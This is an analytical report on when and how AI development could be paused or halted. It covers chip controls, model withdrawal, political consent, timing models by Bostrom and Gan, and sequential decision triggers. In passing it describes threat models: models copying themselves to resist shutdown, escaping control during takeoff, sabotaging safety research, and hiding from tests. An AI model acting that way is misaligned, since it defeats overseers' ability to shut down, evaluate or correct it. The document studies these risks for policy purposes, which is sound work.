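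Honest agents could fail too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-produced safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be confident that its next model was safe when it was not. The test in the running example similarly misses real dangers, and most of the expected loss there comes from false reassurance. Scher and colleagues add that an AI capable of solving the hardest alignment problems might be too dangerous to use, while safer, weaker ones might not solve them in time.

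### Withdrawing a model

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off. Better technology will not necessarily make that harder, but growing dependence on the model might. Barnett expects the visible downsides of restraint to grow as businesses, armed forces and individuals come to rely on AI. Withdrawing a model that helps to run hospitals or power grids could cause serious harm. The sources contain arguments for this trend but no measurements, so its speed is uncertain.

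The law on stopping AI systems already in use is also underdeveloped. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that most proposals address the pace of AI development and leave this problem unresolved. Its suggestions include keeping backup systems that do not depend on AI. These would make a shutdown less disruptive, so they could help keep shutdown available as a fallback even as people use AI more.

Withdrawing a model is much harder once its weights have left the developer's control. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. As long as only a small group has a model's weights, governments might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but they could not easily confirm that they had succeeded.

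Deleting an unreleased model has a similar problem. Training a frontier model normally leaves many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A developer could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Training a dangerous model can therefore permanently weaken an international halt, even if nobody releases the model.

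Future models might also copy themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for some of the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing resources. A model that passes a controlled test might still not survive against people trying to shut it down, and a model that can copy itself may not be dangerous in other ways. But if a dangerous model could copy itself, even extreme measures might fail to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers disabling the global internet, and he thinks even this might not work.

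### Political consent

An international halt also requires governments to agree, and Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to do so. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. The ban would last until superintelligence has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

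By July 2026, supporters of a pause had a more detailed plan. Semafor described that month how the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would have the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years. Opponents of slowing AI quickly criticized the plan. Semafor's writer liked its account of economic growth but compared its politics to a fairy tale. The article also said that, according to China's top diplomat, Beijing was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organization. Countries could eventually negotiate there, but China's support for the organization is far from consent to a halt.

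Cooperation between the US government and AI companies also increased. *The Law of Stop* records that by May, Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the government early access to models for review. In June, OpenAI staggered the release of a model after a request from the Trump administration. These arrangements were voluntary, so they are weak evidence that the government could impose a long halt on a company that objected.

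Opposition to restraint could grow along with the industry. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power and use it against restraint, as they already do against proposed regulation. Large investments that depend on continued progress would give more people a reason to resist.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes, more hopefully, that a moratorium could serve each country's own interests if governments come to see uncontrolled AI as harmful enough. It suggests that this point may be closer than most people assume. But the surveys it cites are from 2023, when about 60 percent of respondents supported a six-month pause, so they cannot show how opinion moved in 2026. The paper also notes that public concern does not necessarily change policy.

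Political consent, unlike the technical conditions, can recover. Barnett rates company influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, but not the release of a dangerous model. A serious incident could therefore make a halt politically possible within weeks, but the incident could also come after the chips or the weights had spread too far for a halt to work.

### How one advance can help one fallback and harm another

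Suppose a company trains a model that can automate most AI research. It would probably be a better safety researcher than any earlier model. But it could also find more efficient algorithms, which would reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous successor. Limits on human researchers would matter less, and a stolen copy would be more harmful. The company's customers might also become more reluctant to give the model up.

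The claim that "the window is closing" is incomplete unless it names the fallback. Barnett uses the phrase for governments' ability to restrain AI development, mainly by controlling chips. The evidence supports his view that this ability is declining, though not necessarily as fast as he suggests. Safety research by AI may still be getting more useful, but that would not mean a halt will be easier to enforce next year.

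This distinction matters especially for a plan that uses both, such as building stronger models until they can do most safety research and then halting while they do it. The earlier inequality then compares how fast better AI researchers make the halt more effective with how likely the halt is to stop being possible as chips spread and algorithms improve. These trends are separate, so evidence about better safety research can't settle when to halt without evidence about chips.

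| Fallback | Direction | Main driver | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt enforced through chips | Closing, though still technically feasible | More efficient algorithms and the spread of chips, partly offset by a concentrated supply chain | High on direction, low on speed |
| Verification of compute use | Improving from a low base | New monitoring methods, most of them still designs or prototypes | Moderate on direction, low on whether the tools would withstand a hostile government |
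| Safety research done by AI | Improving for problems with good tests | More capable models and cheap, repeated experiments | Moderate for measurable problems, low for the hardest ones |
| Switching off a model on the developer's own servers | Available, but probably becoming more costly | Growing dependence on AI | Low on speed |
| Withdrawing a model after its weights have spread | Already closed for widely downloaded models | Copies that nobody can track or recall | High |
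| Political consent to a halt | Unclear | Rising concern and more detailed proposals, set against industry opposition and rivalry between countries | Low |

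## Pausing early or pausing late in AI development

If developers plan to build stronger models before pausing, they still have to decide how strong those models should be when the pause begins. An early pause can protect everything that comes after it. A late pause gives researchers better models to study and more capable AI assistants, but those models are also more dangerous. Recent proposals range from pausing as soon as AI can automate software engineering to moving quickly through that period and pausing briefly at the end.

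### A single launch date

In the simplest model, people decide only when to launch a superintelligent AI. Damon Binder published the model in 2021, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarizes it. Until the launch, humanity could die out from other causes, such as a nuclear war. The launch could itself cause extinction, but that risk falls as safety research progresses. A successful launch removes the other dangers. In this model, launching is irreversible and pausing keeps the choice open, so waiting longer means more restraint.

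The best time to launch is when:

growth rate of the chance of a safe launch = background hazard

The background hazard is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. As with a fallback that improves over time, waiting is worthwhile as long as the improvement outpaces the chance of losing everything in the meantime.

Suppose that a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of causing extinction, that safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, and that the background hazard is 0.2 percent a year. Humanity should then wait about 31 years, until the launch risk falls to 1.9 percent. By then, another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by only about 0.2 percent, and the background hazard would cancel that gain. If the background hazard were 2.5 percent a year, the best wait would be about 9 years, and the launch risk would then be 19 percent. The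 best length of wait depends heavily on which hazard the decision maker counts.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom counts each person's risk of dying. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which he represents as a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will give everyone the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that if it goes badly, everyone will die at once.

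If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, these assumptions justify launching at almost any risk. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, which is more than the 40 years expected without it as long as x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

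The timing rule gives more cautious answers, because people can also launch later at a lower risk. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The yearly hazard of death is m₀ before the launch and m₁, about 0.07 percent, after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. The formula gives these waits:

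| Risk of a launch today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait is 9.4 years. Binder's model gives nearly the same wait at a hazard of 2.5 percent, so most of the difference between 9 and 31 years comes from counting individual deaths instead of human extinction.

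Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If a 50 percent risk falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of the people who could have benefited die. If it falls by 90 percent a year, it is down to about 1 percent after 20 months, and waiting longer gains little. The longest waits are justified at intermediate rates, when research lowers the risk fast enough to be worth waiting for but needs many years to make the risk low. When the initial risk is very high, even slow progress can justify a wait of decades. But with no progress, people should launch immediately if the risk is below 97 percent and never launch if it is above.

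Other assumptions move the launch date by a few years. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years because it makes the centuries of extra life less valuable. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait falls to 6.7 years. But at these rates, even an infinitely good future would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below about 34 percent.

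### Why the pause comes late

The basic formula assumes that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to speed up once researchers have the system they are trying to make safe. He therefore divides the time before launch into phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he deliberately does not define precisely, is ready to deploy. During this phase, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and large-scale deployment, and it has four parts:

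| Phase | Possible length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very fast, because researchers can finally test the real system |
| 2b | About a year | Fast, with help from the system itself |
| 2c | Several years | About as fast as in Phase 1, because the easier problems are gone |
| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow, through basic research or new designs |

He calls the rapid progress at the start of Phase 2 a "safety windfall". Suppose the risk is 30 percent when the system becomes available, halves in the first three months, halves again over the next year, and then falls by 5 percent a year. Applying the basic formula to each period in turn shows that the best pause lasts 15 months, until the windfall ends, and leaves a risk at launch of 7.5 percent. Without the windfall, if the risk had fallen by 5 percent a year from the beginning, it would have been best to launch immediately,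 at the full 30 percent.

If a month in Phase 2 produces much more safety than a month in Phase 1, a developer may do better to shorten Phase 1 and use some of the time saved for a pause. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, Phase 1 would normally last five years, yet in one case the best launch date is only 1.3 years after the start.

A further version lets the developer learn how dangerous the system is. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, and the chance of failing it equals the current risk. The average risk is 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The developer therefore needs a rule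 for responding to results instead of a fixed date. Under the best rule, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and pauses longer if it keeps failing.

### Bad pauses and missing people

Bostrom does not regard his models as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause could be hard to repeat if it came too early. It could also be hard to lift, especially if it were strictly enforced worldwide. It could push research into military projects or less cooperative countries. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Bostrom finds a pause by a leading developer more attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when competitors catch up, but he notes that the current lead is only a few months.

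Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count has drawn stronger criticism than his mathematics. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and considers people's well-being but mostly not their preferences. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving future generations for later work, but Haggstrom holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first.

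Leaving out future generations changes the result considerably. In the case with the 9.4-year wait, if people would give up 5 percent of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 16 years and launch at a risk of 9 percent instead of 19. A fairly small concern for posterity roughly halves the acceptable risk because life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, while the risk keeps falling.

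Consent is harder to add to the model because it concerns who may take the risk as well as how large the risk should be. Haggstrom also points out that some of the results favor immediate launch at a 95 percent risk of doom. In the basic formula, this happens only when safety research makes so little progress that waiting would achieve almost nothing, but it still illustrates what the person-affecting assumption can justify.

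### What a month of pause is worth

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the takeoff period, when Bostrom would often have developers hurry. The period starts at the Automated Coder point described earlier and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan, an economist, measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the frontier covers the upper half of the scale in the last three months because AI accelerates its own development and compute doubles every six months.

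Danger comes from two sources in this model. State hazard is the danger per month of operating an AI system at a given capability level. Step hazard is the danger per unit of advance to a stronger system. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard of the existing system continues. Safety research reduces both hazards in every later month, and the safety yield is the amount of protection that a month of research produces.

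Gan adds the monthly hazards together to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. The value of pausing for a short time, per month, is:

v = mA − w

- **m** is the safety knowledge that a month of pause adds. At the usual level of safety research it is 0.086, which means that a month of work removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard.
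- **A** is the cumulative hazard still ahead, which the new knowledge will reduce. It is 1.386 at the start.
- **w** is the state hazard of the current model during the pause. It is 0.00235 a month at the start, because the first models in the period are not very dangerous.

At the start, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. A one-month pause would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent, assuming the developer then follows the same path at the same pace.

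A month of pause becomes less valuable as takeoff proceeds. Its value turns negative at month 15.9, when pausing with a dangerous model starts to add more hazard than the safety research removes. The table applies Gan's formulas to five possible dates. Its last column shows how productive safety research would have to be, relative to the start of takeoff, for a month of pause to be as valuable as it was then.

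| Pause begins in month | Hazard removed later (mA) | Hazard during the pause (w) | Net value of a month (v) | Safety yield needed to match a month at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 1 times |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.3 times |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 1.9 times |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 5.3 times |

A developer that waits a year before pausing still gets three quarters of the original value per month. Waiting another five months makes the pause harmful. Starting somewhat too early is therefore a much smaller mistake than starting somewhat too late, mainly because w rises about 80-fold over the 17 months.

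The value of a pause also depends on how the developer uses its compute during it. If it moves its capability research compute to safety work, it learns 2.16 times as fast, a one-month pause at the start saves 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, it learns half as fast as usual, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

If compute keeps growing during a pause, the developer can move faster when it resumes. Bostrom lists this among the dangers of pausing, but in Gan's scenario it can help, because the developer spends less time operating each dangerous model as it advances. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, whereas one starting after month 12.8 would raise it. These results assume that step hazard grows only in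 proportion to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, pausing and then developing faster could increase the risk.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The project supplied the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and the estimate that strict safety rules could reduce this probability to about 40 percent. Gan had to choose other numbers, such as the shares of the danger that come from state and step hazard, and describes the results as a scenario.

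The 75 percent figure matters less for timing than one might expect. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. But scaling all the hazards by the same factor does not change the best date for a pause, because it changes the benefit and the exposure equally.

The safety yield estimate is a bigger problem. Gan assumes that the fall from 75 to 40 percent comes from a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute. But the AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for the monthly risk limit described earlier, which would slow companies mostly when their models became dangerous, probably late in development. If Gan had attributed the same improvement to a later 12-month pause, the estimated yield would have been higher. The 0.117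 estimate is therefore not independent evidence that early pauses work well.

### When a later start is better

Two things could make it better to let development continue for a while. Stronger models could make safety research more productive, and early findings could become less useful as models change. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause during which the compute for capability research goes to safety:

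| Safety yield at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in catastrophe probability if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
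| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Among these cases, the best start moves to month 9.2 only if the safety yield triples and half of the early knowledge is lost. Even then, starting at month 9.2 gains only 3.1 points over starting immediately. With a constant yield, losing half of the early knowledge makes a far larger difference of about 16 points, whatever date the developer chooses.

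Month 9.2 is late by the calendar but early in terms of capability and hazard. Under Gan's equations, the frontier has by then covered about 18 percent of the capability scale, and in the baseline scenario about 94 percent of the cumulative hazard is still ahead. A 12-month pause that began then would produce about 39 percent more lasting knowledge than one at the start, while giving up very little protection. This result does not support waiting for much stronger models.

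The best time to start a pause also depends on its length. With a tripled yield and no loss of knowledge, a 12-month pause should start immediately, but under the same equations a one-month pause should start around month 11. A year of research at the start already removes most of the later hazard, so a higher yield adds little and the developer would do better to protect the whole path. A single month removes much less, so the higher yield is worth waiting for. Waiting gains only about half a percentage point, but the result agrees with Bostrom's view that a short pause should come later.

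A slower takeoff can push the best time to start a pause much later. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, losing half of the early knowledge alone moves the best start from month 2.1 to month 21.3. The finding that early pauses usually do better therefore depends partly on assuming a fast takeoff.

### Why a late pause cannot repair a broken ceiling

So far the aim has been to minimize the total hazard. A government might also promise to keep the hazard below a ceiling every month. Gan's main example is a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. With development at full speed, the hazard passes this ceiling in month 13.1.

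A pause that begins after one month's hazard has exceeded the ceiling the government promised can make later months safer, and it may even lower the total hazard. But the government has still broken its promise, because nothing the developer learns afterward can reduce the danger people were already exposed to.

The pause must therefore start while the current model is still safe enough to operate under the ceiling. It must last long enough to bring all later hazards below that ceiling, but no longer than the developer's or country's lead, which is the time it can lose before its nearest rival catches up. Gan sets the lead at 12 months, again following the AI Futures Project.

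If the yield triples and half of the knowledge is lost, no 12-month pause meets all these conditions at a ceiling of 0.0492. Even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to meet them. At a looser ceiling of 0.15, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 qualify. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and later ones start after the ceiling is breached, so a ceiling can require a later pause as well as rule one out. The best qualifying pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the best pause without a ceiling.

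Meeting a strict ceiling requires a lot of safety knowledge. Without any protection, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the main ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. At the estimated yield, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. Only 30 months are available, 18 of full-speed development plus the 12-month lead. If the true yield were below about 57 percent of the estimate, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

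Gan finds one early pause that can keep both. The developer spends the first 12 months using all its compute for safety research, then follows the original development path a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, that path takes one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works if the true yield is at least 69 percent of the estimate, and at that level it leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. However, customers get no service for the full 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside support.

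### The case for slowing down late

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff. It criticizes a fixed limit on research compute because such a limit adds most of its time while models are still relatively weak. It argues that moving too fast is more dangerous later, and that each additional month is also more valuable then because smarter AIs can help with safety research and governance.

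The group still wants aggressive limits from roughly the Automated Coder point, month 0 in Gan's model, and the dispute is mostly about how to distribute the delay after that. The group also accepts one reason to spend more time at lower capability levels: if companies cannot protect their models, slower progress gives rivals less to steal.

One of its proposals would let companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with fixed compute shares, this would slow progress less at low capability levels and more at high ones. Gan compares a stronger version, with a 21-month lag, to minimum compute shares for customers and safety research, and finds that each rule delays development by about a year.

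If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points and the compute shares raise it by 5.4. In that case, both only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and the lag does so when those models are strongest. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, the lag's effect ranges from raising the probability by 12 points to lowering it by 36, while the compute shares lower it in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. However, the compute shares also move compute into safety research from the beginning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

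Gan also finds two conditions under which a late delay works well. The first is that safety research becomes more productive as models or compute grow, which is close to the AI Futures Project's argument. The second is that the danger continues after takeoff, so knowledge gained near the end is still useful for a long time.

### What separates the authors

| | When the catastrophe can happen | What makes a month of waiting harmful | How safety research changes |
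|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | At launch | People die of ordinary causes before they can benefit | Speeds up when AGI is available, then slows |
| Gan, baseline | At any time during takeoff, but not afterward | The current model may cause a catastrophe | Stays equally productive |
| AI Futures Project | At any time, with more danger late in takeoff | Rivals catch up | Becomes more productive with smarter AIs |

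Bostrom's decision to count only existing people explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. At Gan's estimated yield, a year of safety research removes about 64 percent of the danger. If we put that rate and a 75 percent initial risk into Bostrom's basic formula, the best wait is about 3.4 years. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore welcome a 12-month pause if research is that productive.

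A more important difference is when the catastrophe can happen. In Bostrom's models, a developer can study a finished AGI for months, and the system itself causes harm only if the launch goes wrong. One variant adds a separate risk, that near-AGI technology makes the world more dangerous. In Gan's model, an AI can escape control while the company is still developing its successor. The AI Futures Project also worries that a model used for research could sabotage the work or train the next model to serve its own goals.

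This makes a late pause much more dangerous. Bostrom's ordinary mortality is about 0.2 percent a month, while the state hazard in Gan's month 17 is 0.183, nearly 90 times as high. If the developer could contain the model during the pause, for example by switching off most copies and studying the rest in isolation, w would fall. In month 17, containment would have to remove about 69 percent of the state hazard for the pause to do more good than harm. A developer that plans to pause late should therefore show, before building its strongest model, that it can contain that model.

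The remaining disagreement is about how the safety yield changes over time. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both expect a month of research to achieve more with stronger models, but neither measures how much more. If early knowledge stays useful, a one-month pause at month 15 would need nearly twice the yield of one at the start to be worth as much. The experiments with AI safety researchers described earlier suggest that better models can help with measurable problems, but they do not show how much this would reduce catastrophic risk.

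Researchers know only slightly more about how well early safety knowledge applies to later models. In those experiments, the best methods carried over to larger models, which gives some support to an early pause, but the larger models were still small. Developers could learn more by applying safety methods from one generation of frontier models unchanged to the next and measuring how much protection remains. If most of it disappears, early research is worth less and the case for a later pause is stronger.

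## Setting the trigger and preparing the fallback

A government that plans to halt AI training only if necessary, or a developer that plans to pause late, must decide how much evidence of danger should trigger the fallback. Acting on weak evidence causes unnecessary halts, but waiting for strong evidence can delay a halt until it no longer works. In the meantime, either can prepare by making the fallback quicker to start, cheaper and less likely to expire.

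### Wald's two boundaries

A factory inspector who tests items from a batch one at a time must similarly decide when to stop testing and either accept or reject the batch. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described a plan for collecting observations until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator first sets an acceptable risk of wrongly choosing each action.

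For a fallback, let α be the accepted chance of halting when there is no danger, and β the accepted chance of carrying on when there is. After each test, the holder calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Wald's test has two boundaries:

halt if the ratio is at least (1 − β) / α

carry on if the ratio is at most β / (1 − α)

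If the evidence falls between the two thresholds, the holder runs another test. Wald and another statistician, Jacob Wolfowitz, later proved that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Suppose the holder accepts a 10 percent chance of an unnecessary halt but only a 5 percent chance of missing a real danger. The boundaries are then 9.5 and about 0.056. With the earlier test, which catches 80 percent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of safe cases, an alarm multiplies the ratio by 8 and a quiet result multiplies it by about 0.22. After one alarm the holder keeps testing, but a second in a row raises the ratio to 64 and triggers a halt. Two quiet results lower it to 0.049, so the holder carries on. One of each gives 1.8, and the holder keeps testing. If the holder accepted only a 1 percent chance of a miss, carrying on would take three quiet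 results in a row instead of two.

This calculation assumes that errors in different tests are independent. But a model that can hide from a test once may be able to hide from it every time, and repeated tests that find nothing would then be much less reassuring.

Wald's inspector can always test another item, and accepting a batch is final. A fallback may expire before the next test, but if it survives, a government that carries on this month can still halt next month. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a problem of this kind. A company interviews a job candidate who would be either good or bad for it. The interview gives only noisy evidence, and another employer may hire the candidate at any time. The paper shows that rejecting the candidate early is never better than continuing to watch, provided that watching costs nothing. Until the last date,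 the company therefore needs only one boundary, for hiring. Similarly, a government with a fallback needs a boundary for halting, but has no reason to rule out a halt early.

### Why the boundary falls as time runs out

Suppose the holder can run the 80 percent test once a month until a known last date for halting. No harm can occur before that date, and a halt causes a loss of 10 whenever it starts. On the last date, the holder should halt if the probability of danger is above 10 percent, as in the now-or-never rule.

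A month earlier, the one remaining test is worth running only if a quiet result could bring the probability below 10 percent. A quiet result lowers a probability of 33 percent to exactly 10 percent, so the boundary for halting is 33 percent. With two tests left, the holder can wait at any probability below 69 percent, because two quiet results could still make a halt unnecessary.

The last column of the table adds a 10 percent chance each month that the fallback expires early.

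| Tests left before the last date | Halt if the danger is above (fallback secure until then) | Halt if the danger is above (10% monthly chance of early expiry) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 27% |
| 2 | 69% | 38% |
| 3 | 91% | 40% |
| 4 | 98% | 41% |

A holder who estimates the danger at 30 percent should halt on the last date in either case. With one test left, the holder should run it if the fallback is secure, but halt at once if it may expire early. The two columns also differ far from the last date. If the fallback is secure, the holder loses nothing by waiting and can demand near-certainty before halting. If it may expire, extra months make little difference, because the holder cannot count on having them.

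Frazier and Yu (2007) found a similar decline in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, which models how people and animals make decisions under time pressure. For a large class of uncertain deadlines, it is best to act when the evidence reaches a threshold that falls steadily over time. Campbell and colleagues allow for other kinds of deadline and find that the threshold need not fall steadily and may even jump. For example, a government that could lose its power to halt training at an election should lower its trigger beforehand, and could raise it again if it keeps that power.

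### The trigger when the fallback may expire

With perfect evidence due next month, the trigger has a simple formula. Let p be the probability of danger, C the loss from halting and L the loss from the catastrophe. Halting now loses C. If the holder waits and the danger is real, the loss is C if the fallback survives and L if it does not. The expected loss from waiting is therefore:

p × [sC + (1 − s)L]

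The trigger, p*, is the probability at which this equals C:

p* = C / [sC + (1 − s)L]

In the running example, C is 10 and L is 100. At a survival chance of 0.9, the trigger is 10 / (9 + 10), or about 53 percent. The last column shows the trigger if the holder will instead get the result of the earlier test that catches 90 percent of dangers.

| Survival chance (s) | Trigger with perfect evidence next month | Trigger with the 90% test |
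|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 70% | 27% | 22% |
| 50% | 18% | 16% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |

If the evidence will be perfect, raising the expiry risk from 0 to 10 percent lowers the trigger by 47 percentage points, while raising it from 50 to 100 percent lowers the trigger by only 8. A holder who is almost sure that the fallback will survive therefore has the most to lose from overconfidence. For example, if the estimated danger is 40 percent, a holder who believes s is 90 percent would wait, expecting a loss of 7.6. If s is really 70 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 14.8, while halting would lose 10.

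The trigger is also sensitive to the size of the catastrophe. If L were 1,000, which is 100 times the loss from a halt, the trigger at a 90 percent survival chance would fall from 53 to 9 percent. With L that large, the survival chance would have to be 99 percent for the trigger to be about 50 percent.

As before, s must be the survival chance when the danger is real. Campbell and colleagues make a similar assumption about the job market, where strong candidates usually become unavailable sooner than weak ones. In the earlier example, where a halt survives in 60 percent of dangerous worlds and 95 percent of safe ones, the correct trigger is about 22 percent. Using the overall survival chance of 84.5 percent would set the trigger at 42 percent, which is far too high.

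### Dangers that give no warning

The formula assumes that a real danger will become apparent next month. If the chance of a warning before the danger causes harm is w, and there are no false alarms, the holder can replace s with w × s, because waiting helps only if the warning arrives and the fallback survives. With s at 90 percent and w at 50 percent, the trigger falls from 53 to about 17 percent. If there is no warning, the trigger is 10 percent however secure the fallback is.

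If half of all dangers give no warning, a month without one is poor evidence of safety. It lowers a 30 percent probability of danger only to about 18 percent. The holder should still halt at 18 percent, so there was no point in waiting.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, writes that automated AI research could speed up progress quickly and with limited warning. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a more extreme forecast by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who expects that once AI runs the whole research process, advances as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will come at least every 24 hours instead of every three to six months. At that rate, a holder who reviews the evidence monthly would miss about 30 such advances between decisions. Hammond's forecast is speculative, and the Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's independent measurements showed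 no acceleration as of August 2026.

One response is to base the trigger on capability instead of harmful behavior. For example, a government could act when AI can automate research, without waiting for a model to escape. Such a trigger can fire before any harm occurs, but it will also fire if highly capable models turn out to be safe. In the running example, a holder can justify the higher risk of a false alarm when warnings are unlikely, because a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary halt.

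### The time a fallback takes to work

A fallback that takes a year to set up must start a year before it is needed. If the danger depends on a capability that grows exponentially, the trigger should be:

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−lag / doubling time)

The lag is the time between the measurement and when the fallback takes effect. METR's estimates for recent models show the time horizon doubling roughly every four months. If that pace continues, the time horizon will double three times during a 12-month lag, so the holder must act when it is one eighth of the dangerous level.

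Other estimates of the doubling time are longer. The Institute for Progress uses about seven months for software engineering, based on METR's January figures, and about five months for cyber capabilities.

| Lag | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level, if capability doubles every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 87% | 91% |
| 3 months | 59% | 66% | 74% |
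| 12 months | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| 16 months | 6% | 11% | 21% |

Sixteen months is a realistic or even optimistic allowance for new legislation. Members of Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and about 16 months later the Institute for Progress still lists it as a bill. The bill would protect employees who report dangers, which is much less contentious than halting AI training. If a halt also took 16 months, it would have to begin at one sixteenth of the dangerous level, assuming a four-month doubling time.

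Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. With a four-month doubling time and a 12-month lag, the trigger would be 20 hours, already above the 16 hours at which METR warned in May that its measurements were unreliable. With a one-month lag, the trigger would be about 135 hours, and the holder could learn much more before acting if better tests were available by then.

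Mistakes about the growth rate matter more when the lag is long. A holder who triggers a fallback with a 12-month lag at one eighth of the dangerous level will be three months late if capability doubles every three months. If it doubles every seven months, the fallback will take effect at 41 percent of the dangerous level, about nine months early.

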